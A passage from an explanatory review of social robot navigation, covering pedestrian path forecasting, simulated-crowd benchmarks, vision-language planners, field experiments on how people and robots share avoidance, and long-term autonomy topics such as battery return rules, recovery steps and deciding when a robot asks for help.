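| SR-LSTM (neural network) | 0.45 | 0.94 |

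Nearly all of constant velocity's lead over RED came from the hotel scene, where the networks made larger errors because the direction of movement was unfamiliar. In the other four scenes, the two models' average errors differed by at most 0.02 metres. With 20 forecasts per person, constant velocity beat the Social GAN network on average but lost to it in three of the five scenes. It is therefore safer to say that the simple model matched the networks than that it beat them.

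Schöller and colleagues then investigated why the networks' extra information had not helped. When they cut each person's past to a single movement, a network's average error barely changed, from 0.42 to 0.41 metres. Next they gave it the past positions of each person's 12 nearest neighbours, and the error rose to 0.47 metres. Even when they gave it the neighbours' actual future paths, which no robot could have, the error was 0.44 metres. In one case the network still predicted that someone would walk into people who were standing still.

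Pedestrians may still react to each other despite this result. Most people in the recordings were not visibly avoiding anyone, so close encounters had little effect on the average. But a robot on a busy pavement has close encounters all day, and it most needs a good forecast during them.

Neural networks have since achieved lower errors than constant velocity on these recordings. *Real-Time Human Trajectory Prediction from RGB-D for Mobile Robots Using Bi-Mamba* (2026) reports an average error of 0.29 metres and a final error of 0.51 with one forecast per person. These are 26 and 39 per cent lower than the constant-velocity errors from 2019, although the two teams selected tracks differently, which may explain part of the gap. With 20 forecasts, one of the models that *ART* (2026) uses for comparison has an average error of 0.35 metres in the ETH university scene and 0.13 at the hotel, compared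 with 0.43 and 0.19 for constant velocity with random directions.

Turns are still difficult to predict. The Bi-Mamba model usually gets the initial direction right but predicts a gentler curve than the person takes. If someone turns sharply across a robot's path, the model will predict that they reach it later, or further along, than they do. Only live experiments can show whether lower errors on recordings make a real robot move better.

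### Simulated crowds

Testing a planner requires people who move while it moves, so engineers use simulated crowds. Most of the crowd simulators that Alyassi and colleagues list move pedestrians using the social force model or ORCA, a later version of reciprocal velocity obstacles. Engineers also use these crowds to train planners by reinforcement learning. The software tries actions, receives rewards for progress and penalties for collisions, and gradually learns a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that scores well.

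This makes the results circular, because the policy adapts to whatever the programmer assumed about people. Suppose a robot loses 10 points by driving straight at a pedestrian who steps aside, 12 by going round and 500 by hitting someone. If every simulated pedestrian steps aside, the robot always loses fewer points by driving straight, so it learns to do that. Raising the collision penalty to 5,000 would not change what it learns, because it never hits anyone. On a real pavement where one person in 20 has not noticed the robot, it would lose about 35 points on average by driving straight, nearly three times as many as by going round.

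The problem is especially clear when engineers train many copies of one policy together. The copies become good at avoiding one another, but people do not all behave like the robot. Other simulated crowds ignore the robot completely, and it develops the opposite fault of being too cautious because nobody ever makes room for it.

Some engineers add random behaviour to the simulated people or have them treat the robot as another person. Both help, but Alyassi and colleagues argue that neither captures how people respond to robots of different sizes, shapes and ways of moving. Measurements of those responses have to come from real encounters, so engineers can't get them by simulating more people or running the simulation for longer.

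### The 2025 benchmark

Alyassi and colleagues compared nine planners in the same simulator, with crowds that moved by the social force model or ORCA. Three of the planners were classical: ORCA, the social force model and the dynamic window approach, which compares the speeds and turns that a robot can reach in the next moment. The other six were learned:

- An end-to-end planner went straight from laser readings to movement.
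- A position-based planner received people's positions and speeds.
- An attention-based planner also weighed how much each person mattered.
- A prediction-based planner forecast people's paths first.
- A safety-aware planner switched between ORCA and the attention-based planner, depending on how close obstacles were.
- An imitation planner copied 35,000 successful runs by the attention-based planner.

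The crowd density and distance to the goal varied at random within each scenario.

| Scenario | Result |
|---|---|
| Obstacles only | No collisions; ORCA succeeded often but slowly, while learned planners were faster but sometimes ran out of time |
| Doorway | Learned planners were safer and had fewer collisions |
| Corridor | The two groups performed about equally |
| Intersection | Learned planners succeeded more often, especially the prediction-based one |
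| Open space, random movement | Learned planners succeeded more often; classical ones were faster but had more collisions |
| Open space, movement based on ETH and UCY | Learned planners were safer and about as fast |

The prediction-based planner had the highest success rate and speed overall. This supports forecasting people's paths before planning, although that planner also had a more powerful network than some of the others. Alyassi and colleagues conclude that learned planners consistently outperform classical ones, but "consistently" is too strong given the tie in the corridor and ORCA's good results among fixed obstacles. They chart the success rates without printing the figures, so the rankings are clearer than the margins.

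The classical planners had the advantage of receiving the full map and everyone's exact position. The learned planners also had an advantage, because they had trained in the simulator used to test them, with extra practice in the scenarios where they did badly. The learned planners' lead therefore shows that they adapted well to these simulated crowds. A crowd that followed different rules would be a fairer test of whether they can adapt to people.

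All nine planners also came very close to people. Their average closest distance was under 0.4 metres, which many pedestrians would find uncomfortable even without a collision.

### Vision-language models

Most planners represent people as moving points or circles. Two people talking across a corridor may leave a gap wide enough for a robot, and such a planner will drive through it. A vision-language model, which takes in images and text and usually produces text, can recognise the conversation and suggest going round. It typically receives an image from the robot's camera with a written instruction or question. Cai and colleagues describe five ways in which robots use the answer:

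- **Choosing:** another program proposes several safe paths, and the model picks the most considerate one.
- **Scoring:** the model judges possible movements, and the planner adds this judgement to its costs for distance and obstacles.
- **Mapping:** the model labels places and objects on a map that the robot can search using ordinary language.
- **Guiding:** the model marks waypoints or areas of the image that matter, and a simpler planner works out the movement.
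- **Acting:** the model issues a command such as "left" or "stop".

The first four leave the detailed movement to a conventional planner, which can still reject a path that would hit someone. The fifth gives the model more direct control and makes the model's mistakes harder to catch.

Speed is the main obstacle. Cai and colleagues put the delay at hundreds of milliseconds to several seconds, while a robot near people needs to update its movement about ten times a second. Even a lightweight model they describe as efficient produces only about 1.5 answers a second, and a pedestrian walks almost a metre between answers. Robots therefore keep using the last answer until a new one arrives, though the scene may have changed. *G2-Nav* (2026) turns the model's answers into a map of areas to avoid and adds a fast safety check to guard against the delay.

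The models' answers can also be wrong. Cai and colleagues report that the models tested on SocialNav-SUB, a set of questions about scenes with people, had trouble working out where people were and how they were moving. Newer models may do better, but a robot would still need a separate safety check.

### Consulting a model only when people are close

One way to limit the delay is to query the model less often. *Think When It Matters* (Ahmadi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2026) presents HUMA, a system that normally drives the robot with Falcon, a fast policy trained by reinforcement learning. When people have recently been within a metre of the robot too often, HUMA queries a vision-language model for the next few moves. Each query takes about 2.4 seconds, during which a pedestrian walks about 3 metres.

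The table shows results on Social-HM3D, a benchmark of simulated people in scanned indoor spaces. NavThinker is an earlier system that combines planning with reinforcement learning.

| System | Reached the goal | Runs with a human collision |
|---|---|---|
| ORCA | 37.44% | 39.77% |
| Falcon | 56.26% | 41.22% |
| NavThinker | 59.46% | 39.09% |
| HUMA, simulation frozen during requests | 62.07% | 34.48% |
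| HUMA, realistic timing | 56.90% | 40.23% |

HUMA's best result depends on everyone standing still while the model computes its answer, which Ahmadi and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. When they let the simulated people keep moving, HUMA lost almost all the benefit of consulting the model, doing only slightly better than Falcon alone and worse than NavThinker.

Even the best result, HUMA's, is uncertain. HUMA's percentages on this benchmark all correspond to whole numbers of runs out of 174, which suggests that the test had 174 runs. With so few runs, chance alone could shift a success rate by about seven percentage points either way, which is more than HUMA's lead over NavThinker. The result also depended on the setting that triggered HUMA to ask for help. Other settings gave success rates of 56 to 59 per cent, with no steady pattern.

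HUMA did much better on a second set of buildings, Social-MP3D, where it reached the goal in 70.35 per cent of runs and hit someone in 20.82 per cent. The best earlier figures were 51.67 and 37.67 per cent. The gap is too large to dismiss as chance, but Ahmadi and colleagues do not report a test with realistic timing in these buildings.

They also describe a recurring failure in which the model responds correctly to the person in front of the robot, then fills the rest of its plan with "forward". Shorter plans would help, but they would require more requests and therefore more waiting. In a demonstration on a real robot, cameras fixed in the room tracked people's positions, which a robot in a shop or street would have to work out itself.

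### Comparing methods fairly

Simulation makes it easy to compare planners because an engineer can replay the same doorway with the same crowd and change only the planner. It also allows collisions that would be unethical to arrange with real people. But these comparisons are valid only within one test. In *A short methodological review on social robot navigation benchmarking*, Chhetri, Torrejón and colleagues (2025) report that researchers still have no agreed benchmarking standard, so two teams can reach opposite conclusions about the same method. *SocNavBench* is meant to solve this with a shared simulator, scenarios drawn from recordings of real pedestrians and a common set of measures.

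A shared simulator would make the rankings more reliable, but it would not show how often robots would collide with real people. HUMA's 34 per cent depends on how many simulated people the programmers put in each building and how they made them move. Engineers have good reason to fix a planner that often fails in simulation before a live trial, but a planner that never fails may have been tested only with simulated people who were easy to avoid.

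Comfort is harder still to simulate. HUMA's personal-space score counts the moments when nobody is within a metre of the robot, so it gives the same result for a man who jumps back in alarm and a child who walks up out of curiosity. Cai and colleagues therefore recommend checking such automatic measures against the opinions of people who have encountered the robot.

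## Experiments in which people share space with a robot

Unlike simulated pedestrians, people in a live experiment decide for themselves how to react to a robot, so these experiments can test whether people will help avoid collisions with it, as cooperative planning assumes. They can also test whether people coordinate better with a robot whose movements reveal what it is about to do.

### The cafeteria trial

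The main early evidence for cooperative planning comes from Caltech's Chandler dining hall, where Trautman tested his joint forecasts at peak hours. *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, by Trautman, Ma and colleagues, describes about three months of testing in which a wheeled robot crossed 6 metres of floor between a buffet, a pizza counter and a drinks fountain. The diners had not volunteered, but signs at the doors warned them about the robot. At first they barely noticed it in a crowd, so the researchers built it up to roughly the shape of a human torso and gave it a sun hat and a tablet for a face.

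An operator stayed nearby and stopped the robot if it came within a metre of someone and neither of them was making progress towards avoiding a collision. The researchers counted such a run as unsafe, so these rates are not collision rates. They completed 488 runs, including the following:

| Method | Runs | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Planner that expects no cooperation | 126 | 63% |
| Joint forecast, one goal per person | 89 | 28% |
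| Joint forecast, several possible goals per person | 108 | 19% |
| Human teleoperation | 85 | None, by design |

The planner that did not account for cooperation was unsafe in more than half of its runs at densities of 0.3 people per square metre or more, and in more than 80 per cent at 0.55 or more. The best planner using a joint forecast was unsafe in less than 30 per cent of its runs at densities up to 0.65. Above 0.8, when diners stood nearly shoulder to shoulder, both kinds of planner failed consistently. A reactive planner, which could only drive straight ahead or stop, was always safe but made no progress above 0.55.

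The overall rates exaggerate the benefit of expecting cooperation, because the non-cooperative planner faced denser crowds. It made 16 runs in the two densest groups, while the planner with the best joint forecast made only five, all of them unsafe. The counts that Trautman and colleagues give for each density suggest that, with the same mix of densities, this planner would have been unsafe in about 32 per cent of runs, which is still half the non-cooperative planner's rate.

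Trautman and colleagues attribute the difference to where the robots went. With the non-cooperative planner, the robot could find no way through the people, so it crept along the walls, where its steering was not precise enough. With the joint forecast, it drove into the crowd, and people made room. The journal version, *Robot navigation in dense human crowds* (2015), calls a model of cooperation "critical", although it revises the density at which the best planner matched human operators from nearly 1 person per square metre down to nearly 0.8.

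However, the trial compared planners and did not measure what share of the collision avoidance the diners did. A planner can benefit from expecting people to cooperate even if they do much less than half of the avoidance.

### Five forecasts in one small workspace

Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance*, measured people's share directly. Two participants at a time built towers of coloured blocks at six small tables around the edge of a square workspace, 3.5 metres on each side. The researchers placed the blocks so that the participants kept crossing the middle. A robot drove from table to table, supposedly to monitor their progress.

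The researchers ran the experiment at the University of Michigan with a slim 24.5-kilogram robot called Stretch, and at LAAS-CNRS, a laboratory in Toulouse, with a PR2, which weighs 227 kilograms and is twice as wide. They analysed data from 40 people at each site. Every pair worked through five trials of about three and a half minutes. The robot's controller stayed the same throughout, and only its forecast of the people changed:

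- With no prediction, the robot did not perceive the people at all.
- The static forecast assumed that they would stay where they were.
- The constant-velocity forecast assumed that they would keep their speed and direction.
- The Human Scene Transformer (HST), a neural network, forecast joint paths for the people and the robot after training on a recorded crowd.
- CoHAN, a cooperative planner, calculated paths for the people and the robot together and expected both sides to give way.

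Stratton and colleagues class the last two as cooperative, although the transformer learned whatever cooperation its training data contained rather than having it built in. The table gives each forecast's average displacement error in metres.

| Forecast | Michigan | Toulouse |
|---|---|---|
| Static | 1.44 | 1.25 |
| Constant velocity | 1.15 | 0.93 |
| HST | 1.20 | 1.09 |
| CoHAN | 1.51 | 0.95 |

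The constant-velocity model had the lowest error at both sites, but its error was more than twice the 0.39 metres that Schöller and colleagues measured on recorded crowds over the same 4.8 seconds. People fetching blocks stop, turn and reach far more often than people crossing a campus.

At both sites, participants completed fewer steps of their task per second when the forecasts were more accurate. They walked more smoothly when forecast error was lower, but their ratings of discomfort and workload showed no reliable connection with it.

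Accuracy may have been linked to lower productivity because the busiest participants were the hardest to forecast. Forecast errors, measured in metres, are larger for someone who hurries between tables than for someone who stands at one. The link therefore does not prove that good forecasts slow people down, but it gives engineers no reason to expect that a lower error alone will help the people around a robot.

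The robot that ignored people gave higher team productivity than either cooperative model. This is partly because the researchers averaged the person's rate of progress with the robot's, and a robot that never waits for anyone reaches more tables. Participants felt more discomfort around it than around the transformer-guided robot, but they also walked more smoothly around it than around any other, and some said it "seemed more predictable". A robot that holds its course at 0.3 metres per second is easy to walk around. At walking speed, the same policy would leave people much less time to get out of its way.

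CoHAN did worst with participants, who took less direct paths around it than around any other version and found it more frustrating than the robot that assumed they would stand still. Its calculations were also the slowest, so the robot updated its plan eight times a second, compared with 50 for the simple forecasts. Early tests suggested that this was fast enough, but the experiment cannot separate the effect of slower updates from that of expecting cooperation.

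People sometimes fared worse when the robot moved more efficiently. At both sites, people walked faster when the robot took a more roundabout route. In Toulouse, when the robot moved faster and more directly, people took less direct paths and reported more discomfort.

### How equal errors hide different mistakes

Suppose a woman walks at 1 metre per second towards a table 3 metres away, and a robot plans to cross in front of the table. One forecast puts her speed at 0.75 metres per second and another at 1.25. After one, two and three seconds, each forecast of her position is off by 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 metres, so both have an average displacement error of 0.5 metres.

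The two forecasts have the same score but lead the robot to act differently. In the slow forecast, she reaches the table after four seconds, so the robot sets off and is in her way when she arrives a second early. In the fast forecast, she arrives after 2.4 seconds, so the robot waits and she passes freely.

Stratton and colleagues grouped their forecasts into bands of nearly equal error. Within each band, the forecasts still differed widely in how well they matched the person's speed and how directly she walked. An engineer choosing between two predictors should therefore also compare them on both measures.

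### Measuring who gives way

Distance alone cannot reveal who avoided whom. Wenzel and Probst (2025), in *Spotting the Unfriendly Robot*, showed this by simulating two parties who approach each other head-on. They proposed a measure called responsibility, which starts from how closely the two would pass if both kept their present velocity:

conflict = max(0, 1 − predicted closest distance / (r₁ + r₂))

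Here r₁ and r₂ are the radii of the two parties, treated as circles. Conflict is 1 when they are heading straight for each other and 0 when they will just miss. At each moment, the measure credits a party with how much lower the conflict is than it would have been if that party had not changed its velocity. It then adds up these reductions and divides the total by the conflict at the start.

Suppose a robot and a woman, each with a radius of 0.3 metres, are heading straight for each other. She changes course so that their centres would pass 0.45 metres apart, which cuts the conflict from 1 to 0.25. The robot then turns slightly, raising the distance to 0.6 metres and cutting the conflict to zero. Her responsibility is 0.75 and the robot's is 0.25.

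| Who gives way in the simulation | Robot's responsibility | Person's responsibility | Distance kept (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Person only | 0 | 1 | 1.18 |
| Robot only | 1 | 0 | 1.18 |
| Both | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.54 |

A robot that barges through and a robot that does all the avoiding keep exactly the same distance, but their responsibility scores are opposite.

Stratton and colleagues applied the measure to their participants and averaged it over time:

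| Site | Robot's responsibility | People's responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.032 | −0.041 |
| Toulouse | 0.183 | 0.024 |

The averages are small partly because the score is zero whenever nobody is on course for a collision. At both sites, people did less to avoid collisions than the robot did. The negative figure for Michigan means that people's changes of course, on average, made a collision more likely.

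That does not necessarily make them inconsiderate. In *Responsibility and Engagement*, Probst, Wenzel and Dasi (2025) later scored actions that reduce a conflict separately from those that intensify it, and they warn that neither score is a moral judgement. For example, a pedestrian whom a robot overtakes may take no responsibility for reducing the conflict without doing anything wrong. Their measure also assumes that everyone would otherwise have walked straight on, so a participant who turned from the blocks to a table with the robot in front of it would have counted as intensifying the conflict just by doing her job. In Michigan, people often reached around the small robot while it stood at their table, and it sometimes got stuck there.

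CoHAN's forecasts assume that people and robots do equal shares of the work of avoiding each other, so they should be less accurate when people do less. CoHAN's error was 0.56 metres higher in Michigan than in Toulouse, while the other methods' errors were only 0.11 to 0.22 metres higher. Stratton and colleagues suspect that people found the small robot easier to ignore than the large one, but they cannot be sure because the Michigan participants were also younger and lived in a different country.

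These results rule out equal sharing as a safe default, but they do not overturn the cafeteria trial's findings. Two people in 12.25 square metres is a density of 0.16 people per square metre, about half the density at which the non-cooperative planner in the cafeteria became unsafe most of the time. A robot needs less cooperation in such a sparse room, though the tables made this one tighter than the figure suggests. Joint forecasts have also done well in another laboratory. *SICNav-Diffusion* (2025) reports 240 runs with one to three people. In one encounter it describes, a robot using a constant-velocity forecast drove towards someone and both had to detour, whereas a joint forecast kept everyone closer to their shortest paths. Engineers can reasonably plan for some cooperation in a crowd, but they should measure how much people cooperate where the robot will work.

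### Motion that reveals what the robot will do

People may find it easier to cooperate if they can tell early what a robot intends. In 2013, Anca Dragan and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University defined legible motion as motion that lets an observer infer the robot's intent quickly and confidently. They distinguished it from predictable motion, which matches what an observer expects once she knows the goal:

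legible path = the path that maximises P(goal | path so far)

predictable path = the path that maximises P(path | goal)

Suppose a robot arm is reaching for the right-hand bottle of two that stand close together. The predictable movement is nearly straight, and an observer cannot tell during the first half which bottle the arm will pick up. A legible movement swings out to the right at the start, which makes it longer but lets the observer identify the bottle sooner. Dragan and colleagues tested this by showing people the first part of a recorded movement and asking them to guess the goal.

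In a corridor, the observer is also walking, and she already knows that the robot is heading for the other end. She needs to know on which side it will pass her. Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026), in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, tested which kind of intent a robot should display. Each of 45 participants, with an average age of 22, repeatedly walked along a hallway 2 metres wide to put stickers on boards at either end, while a Stretch robot came the other way at up to 0.33 metres per second. They met five versions of it:

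- The goal version moved so as to make its destination clear.
- The fixed-side version signalled a passing side that the researchers had chosen at random.
- The adaptive-side version signalled whichever side the person seemed less likely to take.
- The Social Momentum version reinforced whichever passing side was already emerging from both parties' movements.
- The plain version avoided collisions without signalling anything.

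Participants rated competence and discomfort on a scale from 1 to 9. Goyal and colleagues also measured how long before the moment of closest approach a comfortable gap of 0.8 metres was assured, and what share of the avoidance the robot did.

| Version | Competence | Discomfort | Gap assured (seconds ahead) | Robot's share of avoiding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Momentum | 5.75 | 2.52 | 1.63 | 0.23 |
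| Adaptive side | 5.66 | 2.30 | 1.16 | 0.19 |
| Fixed side | 5.05 | 2.95 | 1.22 | 0.18 |
| Plain | 5.05 | 2.53 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| Goal | 4.62 | 3.09 | 0.08 | 0.09 |

All three versions that clearly signalled a side caused less abrupt human movement than the plain robot, but participants rated only the two adaptive versions as more competent, by 0.6 to 0.7 points. The fixed-side robot signalled its side early and then did not adjust to the side the person chose. The goal version did worst because it kept moving straight down the corridor to show where it was going, even when someone was in the way.

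The experiment gives weaker evidence that people could tell sooner where the robot was going. When Goyal and colleagues asked them directly whether they could tell this quickly, their answers did not differ significantly between versions. The measured gap did differ, but a robot that swerves early widens the gap even if the person never looks at it. The benefit may therefore come partly from the robot getting out of the way.

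Even the best version did less than a quarter of the avoiding, whereas in the table-top task the robot did more of it than people did. The scores are not on the same scale, though, and a person walking three times as fast as a robot can change the predicted gap more easily. The task probably matters too, because it is easier to drift sideways while walking down an empty corridor than while reaching for a block.

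### When the pedestrian is distracted

In Goyal and colleagues' model, distraction works like a low β in the noisy-rationality formula. The less attention a pedestrian pays, the less she learns from the robot's early movements about which side it will pass on.

The researchers recruited another 45 people to test the effect of distraction. While walking, these participants listened to a spoken passage and answered questions about it on a phone. They met the plain, adaptive-side and Social Momentum versions. They walked at 0.96 metres per second instead of 1.11 and reported about twice the mental effort.

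Participants' ratings of the three robots did not differ significantly, but they walked significantly more smoothly around Social Momentum than around the plain robot. The difference in average acceleration was 0.12, 0.19 and 0.25 metres per second squared at slow, medium and fast walking paces, respectively. Social Momentum assured a comfortable gap 2.35 seconds ahead, compared with 1.78 seconds for the adaptive side and 0.81 seconds for the plain robot.

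The formal test found no evidence that distraction changed the effect of any version, despite the paper's title. With 45 people in each group, the test could easily have missed a modest change. It is safer to conclude that early sideways movement still helps a distracted walker, whether or not she notices it, and that a questionnaire may not detect the benefit.

### Moving aside early in a residential building

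A robot that delivers parcels in an apartment building meets people in long, quiet hallways, where it can see them from far away. In *Look Further*, Shiba, Obata and colleagues (2025) tested whether such a robot should react to people much earlier than robots usually do. Their employer, Woven by Toyota, built the robot for a new town near Mount Fuji. It is 65 centimetres wide and travels at 0.4 metres per second. Unlike the robots in the Michigan and Toulouse experiments, it detected people with its own cameras and laser scanners.

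In a pilot with ten people, a robot seemed abrupt when it moved aside only 2 or 4 metres from a person. At 6 metres some people still found it uncomfortably close, and at 10 metres some found it confusing. The researchers settled on 8 metres, which gives someone walking at 1.3 metres per second nearly five seconds' notice.

In the main study, 42 company employees walked down a mock hallway towards the robot. In one version, the robot drove in the middle and moved to the left, the customary side in Japan, when they were 8 metres apart. In the others, it was already on the left and either kept its speed, or slowed or stopped at 1.2 metres. On seven-point scales, participants gave the early move 5.15 for safety, 5.49 for smoothness and 5.43 for politeness. They rated it significantly safer and smoother than all the alternatives, and more polite than keeping speed or slowing down. The early move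 did not save them time, although some felt that it had.

The early move also took the robot 20 centimetres closer to the wall than the other versions did, so some of its higher rating may reflect the extra room. Even so, people's comments support the idea that they wanted a sign that the robot had noticed them. One said that seeing the robot recognise and avoid them made them feel secure.

At a blind corner, where the robot could not see anyone from 8 metres away, no version was clearly best. Some participants barely noticed a difference, and others disliked the robot swinging wide before a turn. Early signals help only when the robot and the person can see each other early, so a robot needs another approach at blind corners, such as a light or a sound.

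### A robot that wants to talk

Robots that approach people, for example to hand out leaflets, have to stop when someone is not interested. *Model of Spatial Human-Agent Interaction with Consideration for Others* (Sakamoto and Takeuchi, 2026) uses a single number, ψ, to set how quickly the robot adjusts to the person. The robot estimates from her movements how much she wants to engage with it, and at each step it closes a fraction ψ of the gap between its own wish to engage and hers. If her wish stays the same, the robot closes about 10 per cent of the gap in 100 steps with ψ at 0.001, and 63 per cent with ψ at 0.01. If she is not interested, the higher value brings the robot much closer to leaving her alone.

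A virtual reality experiment tested the model with twenty-three students, who walked on a treadmill towards poles or towards an object in the hands of a virtual robot. The robot used one of three values of ψ or wandered at random. When the goal was a pole, the least considerate robot made students deviate more from their direct line. Their average deviation was 0.29, on a scale where 0 is straight ahead and 1 is sideways, compared with 0.20 to 0.22 for the other robots. The difference was large relative to the variation between trials (Cohen's f of 0.55, where 0.4 is conventionally large). Students also seemed to avoid that robot more as a trial went on, which suggests that even ten short encounters can change how people behave.

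The randomly wandering robot got in students' way no more than the considerate ones did. But when students wanted something from it, they had to travel more than three times as far to reach it as to reach any of the robots that used the model, all of which came to meet them.

The statistical tests overstate the certainty of these results because they treated 54 trials as if each came from a different person, although many students completed two or three. A virtual robot also makes no motor noise and cannot hurt anyone, so people may tolerate its approach when they would avoid a real robot.

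### Volunteers, speed and rare events

Most of the physical robots in these experiments moved at 0.3 to 0.4 metres per second, about a quarter of walking pace. In *Empirical Prediction of Pedestrian Comfort in Mobile Robot Pedestrian Encounters* (2026), however, an operator drove a robot at 1.4 and 2.8 metres per second past 32 volunteers who believed it was driving itself. Their comfort ratings varied more at the higher speed, so the average rating predicts any one person's comfort less accurately when the robot is fast.

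Experiments with operator-driven robots can also make encounters look better than they would be in service. Jafari, Nguyen and Liu (2026), in *Stability and Comfort in Mobile Robot-Pedestrian Interactions*, found that people were less comfortable with two autonomous methods than with remote control, apparently because the robot moved less smoothly under the autonomous methods.

Volunteers may be unusually well disposed to robots. *Empirical Prediction of Pedestrian Comfort* notes that its participants probably reported too much comfort for this reason, and 20 of the 32 were already familiar with mobile robots. Volunteers are also mostly young. In Stratton and colleagues' experiment, 69 of the 80 participants were under 30. *Empirical Pedestrian Safety Assessment in a Mobile Robot* (2026) relied on ten male students who answered a notice in a mechanical engineering department. Shiba and colleagues'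 employees ranged from their twenties to their fifties, but the researchers excluded one participant from the analysis for deliberately provoking the robot, and a robot in a public building will meet people who do this.

This bias affects absolute scores more than comparisons. If every volunteer adds a point out of goodwill, the 0.7-point gap in competence between Social Momentum and the plain robot stays the same, but the score of 5.75 is too high. Comparisons can still mislead if people who are older or more wary than the volunteers would prefer a different robot.

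Short experiments are worst at measuring rare events. If researchers watch 1,000 encounters and see no collision, the true rate could still be as high as about three in 1,000, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. At that rate, a robot that passes 200 people a day would hit about four people a week.

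## Long trials of robots that must keep themselves running

In most laboratory experiments, researchers charge the robot, restart its software and clear up after it between sessions. A robot that works in a hospital or an office for weeks has to do much of this itself. In long trials, robots have stopped because of flat batteries, crashed programs and faulty power cables.

### Getting home before the battery runs out

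A robot has to turn back while it still has enough energy to reach its charger:

energy needed = power × distance to the charger / speed + reserve

Suppose a robot draws 60 watts, travels at 0.5 metres per second and is 900 metres from its charger. The trip back takes half an hour and uses 30 watt-hours. With a reserve of 20 watt-hours for detours and closed doors, the robot must turn back when it has 50 watt-hours left. It should make the same calculation before it accepts a job. A 40-minute job that ends at this spot uses another 40 watt-hours, so the robot should recharge first if it has less than 90 watt-hours.

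Notomista and Egerstedt (2019), in *Persistification of Robotic Tasks*, build the rule into the robot's controller. At each moment, the robot makes the smallest change to its intended movement that will keep the battery from ever running out. They use a control barrier function, which limits how fast a safety margin can shrink:

rate of change of h ≥ −γh

Here h is the energy the robot has beyond what it needs to get home, and γ sets how quickly it may use up that margin. In the example, driving directly away from the charger reduces h at a rate of 120 watts, because the robot uses 60 watts and the energy it needs for the trip home grows at the same rate. Working on the spot at the same power reduces h at 60 watts, and driving straight home leaves it unchanged. If γ is 2 per hour, the robot can drive away until h falls to 60 watt-hours and work on the spot until h falls to 30. After that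 it has to start moving back.

Notomista and Egerstedt demonstrated the method in simulation and on a team of wheeled robots. In a building, its reliability depends on the accuracy of the estimate of the energy needed. An old battery may hold less than the software assumes, and a locked door can double the distance back.

### Checking parts, position and map

A robot also has to notice when one of its own parts has stopped working properly. *The STRANDS Project* (Hawes, Burbridge and colleagues, 2017) describes how a European research team did this for robots in offices and a care home. A monitoring program checked how often each component sent data. If a camera that normally sends 30 images a second sends only two, for example, such a program can restart the camera's software. The robots also relaunched programs that crashed. They ran most programs only when a task required them, which saved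 power and left fewer programs to go wrong.

To find its position, a STRANDS robot compared its laser readings with a map. It considered many possible positions and favoured those that best fit the readings. If even the best position puts a wall 2 metres away but the laser measures 5, the robot is probably lost. People make this check harder by standing in front of the laser. Some museum visitors lined up to look like a wall to Rhino, a robot guide. Burgard (1999) reports that Rhino could still find its position when people corrupted more than half of its readings, because it filtered out the suspect ones.

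As a simpler safeguard, the STRANDS robots also reset their position estimate to the charger's known location whenever they docked, so errors could build up only between charges.

Maps go out of date as people move furniture and close doors. *Artificial Intelligence for Long-Term Robot Autonomy* (Kunze, Hawes and colleagues, 2018) surveys several remedies. A robot can store several versions of a place and use the one that best fits what it sees. It can also rely on features that stay the same for months, or learn patterns of change, such as a door that is open only during office hours. Deleting old information is risky because a blocked corridor may be clear again the next day.

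The STRANDS robots found their position using a fixed map, since walls rarely move, but they kept updating their knowledge of the routes. Each time a robot drove along a stretch, it logged how long this took and whether it got through. For example, the short way to a ward might take 40 seconds but fail one time in five, while a longer way takes 55 seconds and fails one time in 50. If each failure adds two minutes, the short way averages 64 seconds and the long way about 57, so the robot should take the long way. The software also looked for daily and weekly patterns in these logs, so the best route could depend on the time of day.

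### A ladder of recovery actions

When a robot cannot continue, it usually tries the cheapest remedy first. Suppose a hospital robot finds a trolley across its corridor:

1. **Retry:** it waits a few seconds and tries the same path again, in case someone moves the trolley.
2. **Back off:** it reverses along the path it came by, to get room to turn.
3. **Replan:** it clears old obstacles from its map and looks for another route.
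4. **Restart:** it restarts its sensor software, in case the obstacle is not really there.
5. **Ask:** it requests help from someone nearby or from a remote assistant.
6. **Stop safely:** it parks where it blocks nobody and waits for staff.

Trying the steps in this order saves time. If waiting takes 10 seconds and works three times in ten, backing off takes 40 seconds and works half the time, and asking takes three minutes, the average is 101 seconds. Asking first takes at least 180 seconds. The order also interrupts people less often, because only 35 of every 100 blockages lead to a request for help.

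The robot has to remember what it has already tried. Many newer robots run on foundation models, which are large neural networks trained on broad collections of data. These models can take in only a limited stretch of recent events. The review *Foundation Models in Robotics* (2026) reports that these robots often repeat failed actions, because the earlier failure may be too far back for the model to take in.

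A robot that recovers from a fault should still log it, so that someone can fix the cause. Thierauf and Scheutz, in *What Matters for Designing Reliable Systems*, propose recording the cause of each failure, the conditions in which it occurred and its effect on the mission. They studied Sentry, an underwater research robot. On one dive, an external methane sensor caused uneven drag, and Sentry wandered off its survey lines at speeds above 0.6 metres per second. It still completed the survey at the planned depths, so a log of successes and failures alone might have missed the problem. Because the crew recorded the speed at which the wandering began, they could limit later surveys to 0.6 metres per second.

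### Deciding when to ask

A robot needs to ask for help often enough to avoid mistakes, but not so often that it saves its owners little work. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents KnowNo, a method for setting this balance in robots that use a language model to choose their next action. For the instruction "place the bowl in the microwave", the model lists four possible actions, the software adds a fifth option for anything not listed, and the model gives each option a confidence score. The robot discards every option that scores below a threshold. If exactly one is left, the robot acts on it. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

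KnowNo sets the threshold by conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past examples with known answers. Engineers rank the examples by how much confidence the model gave to the correct action, from highest to lowest, and take the example at position

k = (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up

where N is the number of examples and ε is the failure rate that they are willing to accept. Suppose there are nine examples, in which the correct action had confidences of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.50, 0.35 and 0.10. For a success rate of 80 per cent, k is 8 and the threshold is 0.35. For 90 per cent, k is 9 and the threshold is 0.10.

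| Instruction | Most likely actions | 80% target | 90% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the bowl in the microwave | Plastic bowl 0.50, metal bowl 0.38 | Asks | Asks |
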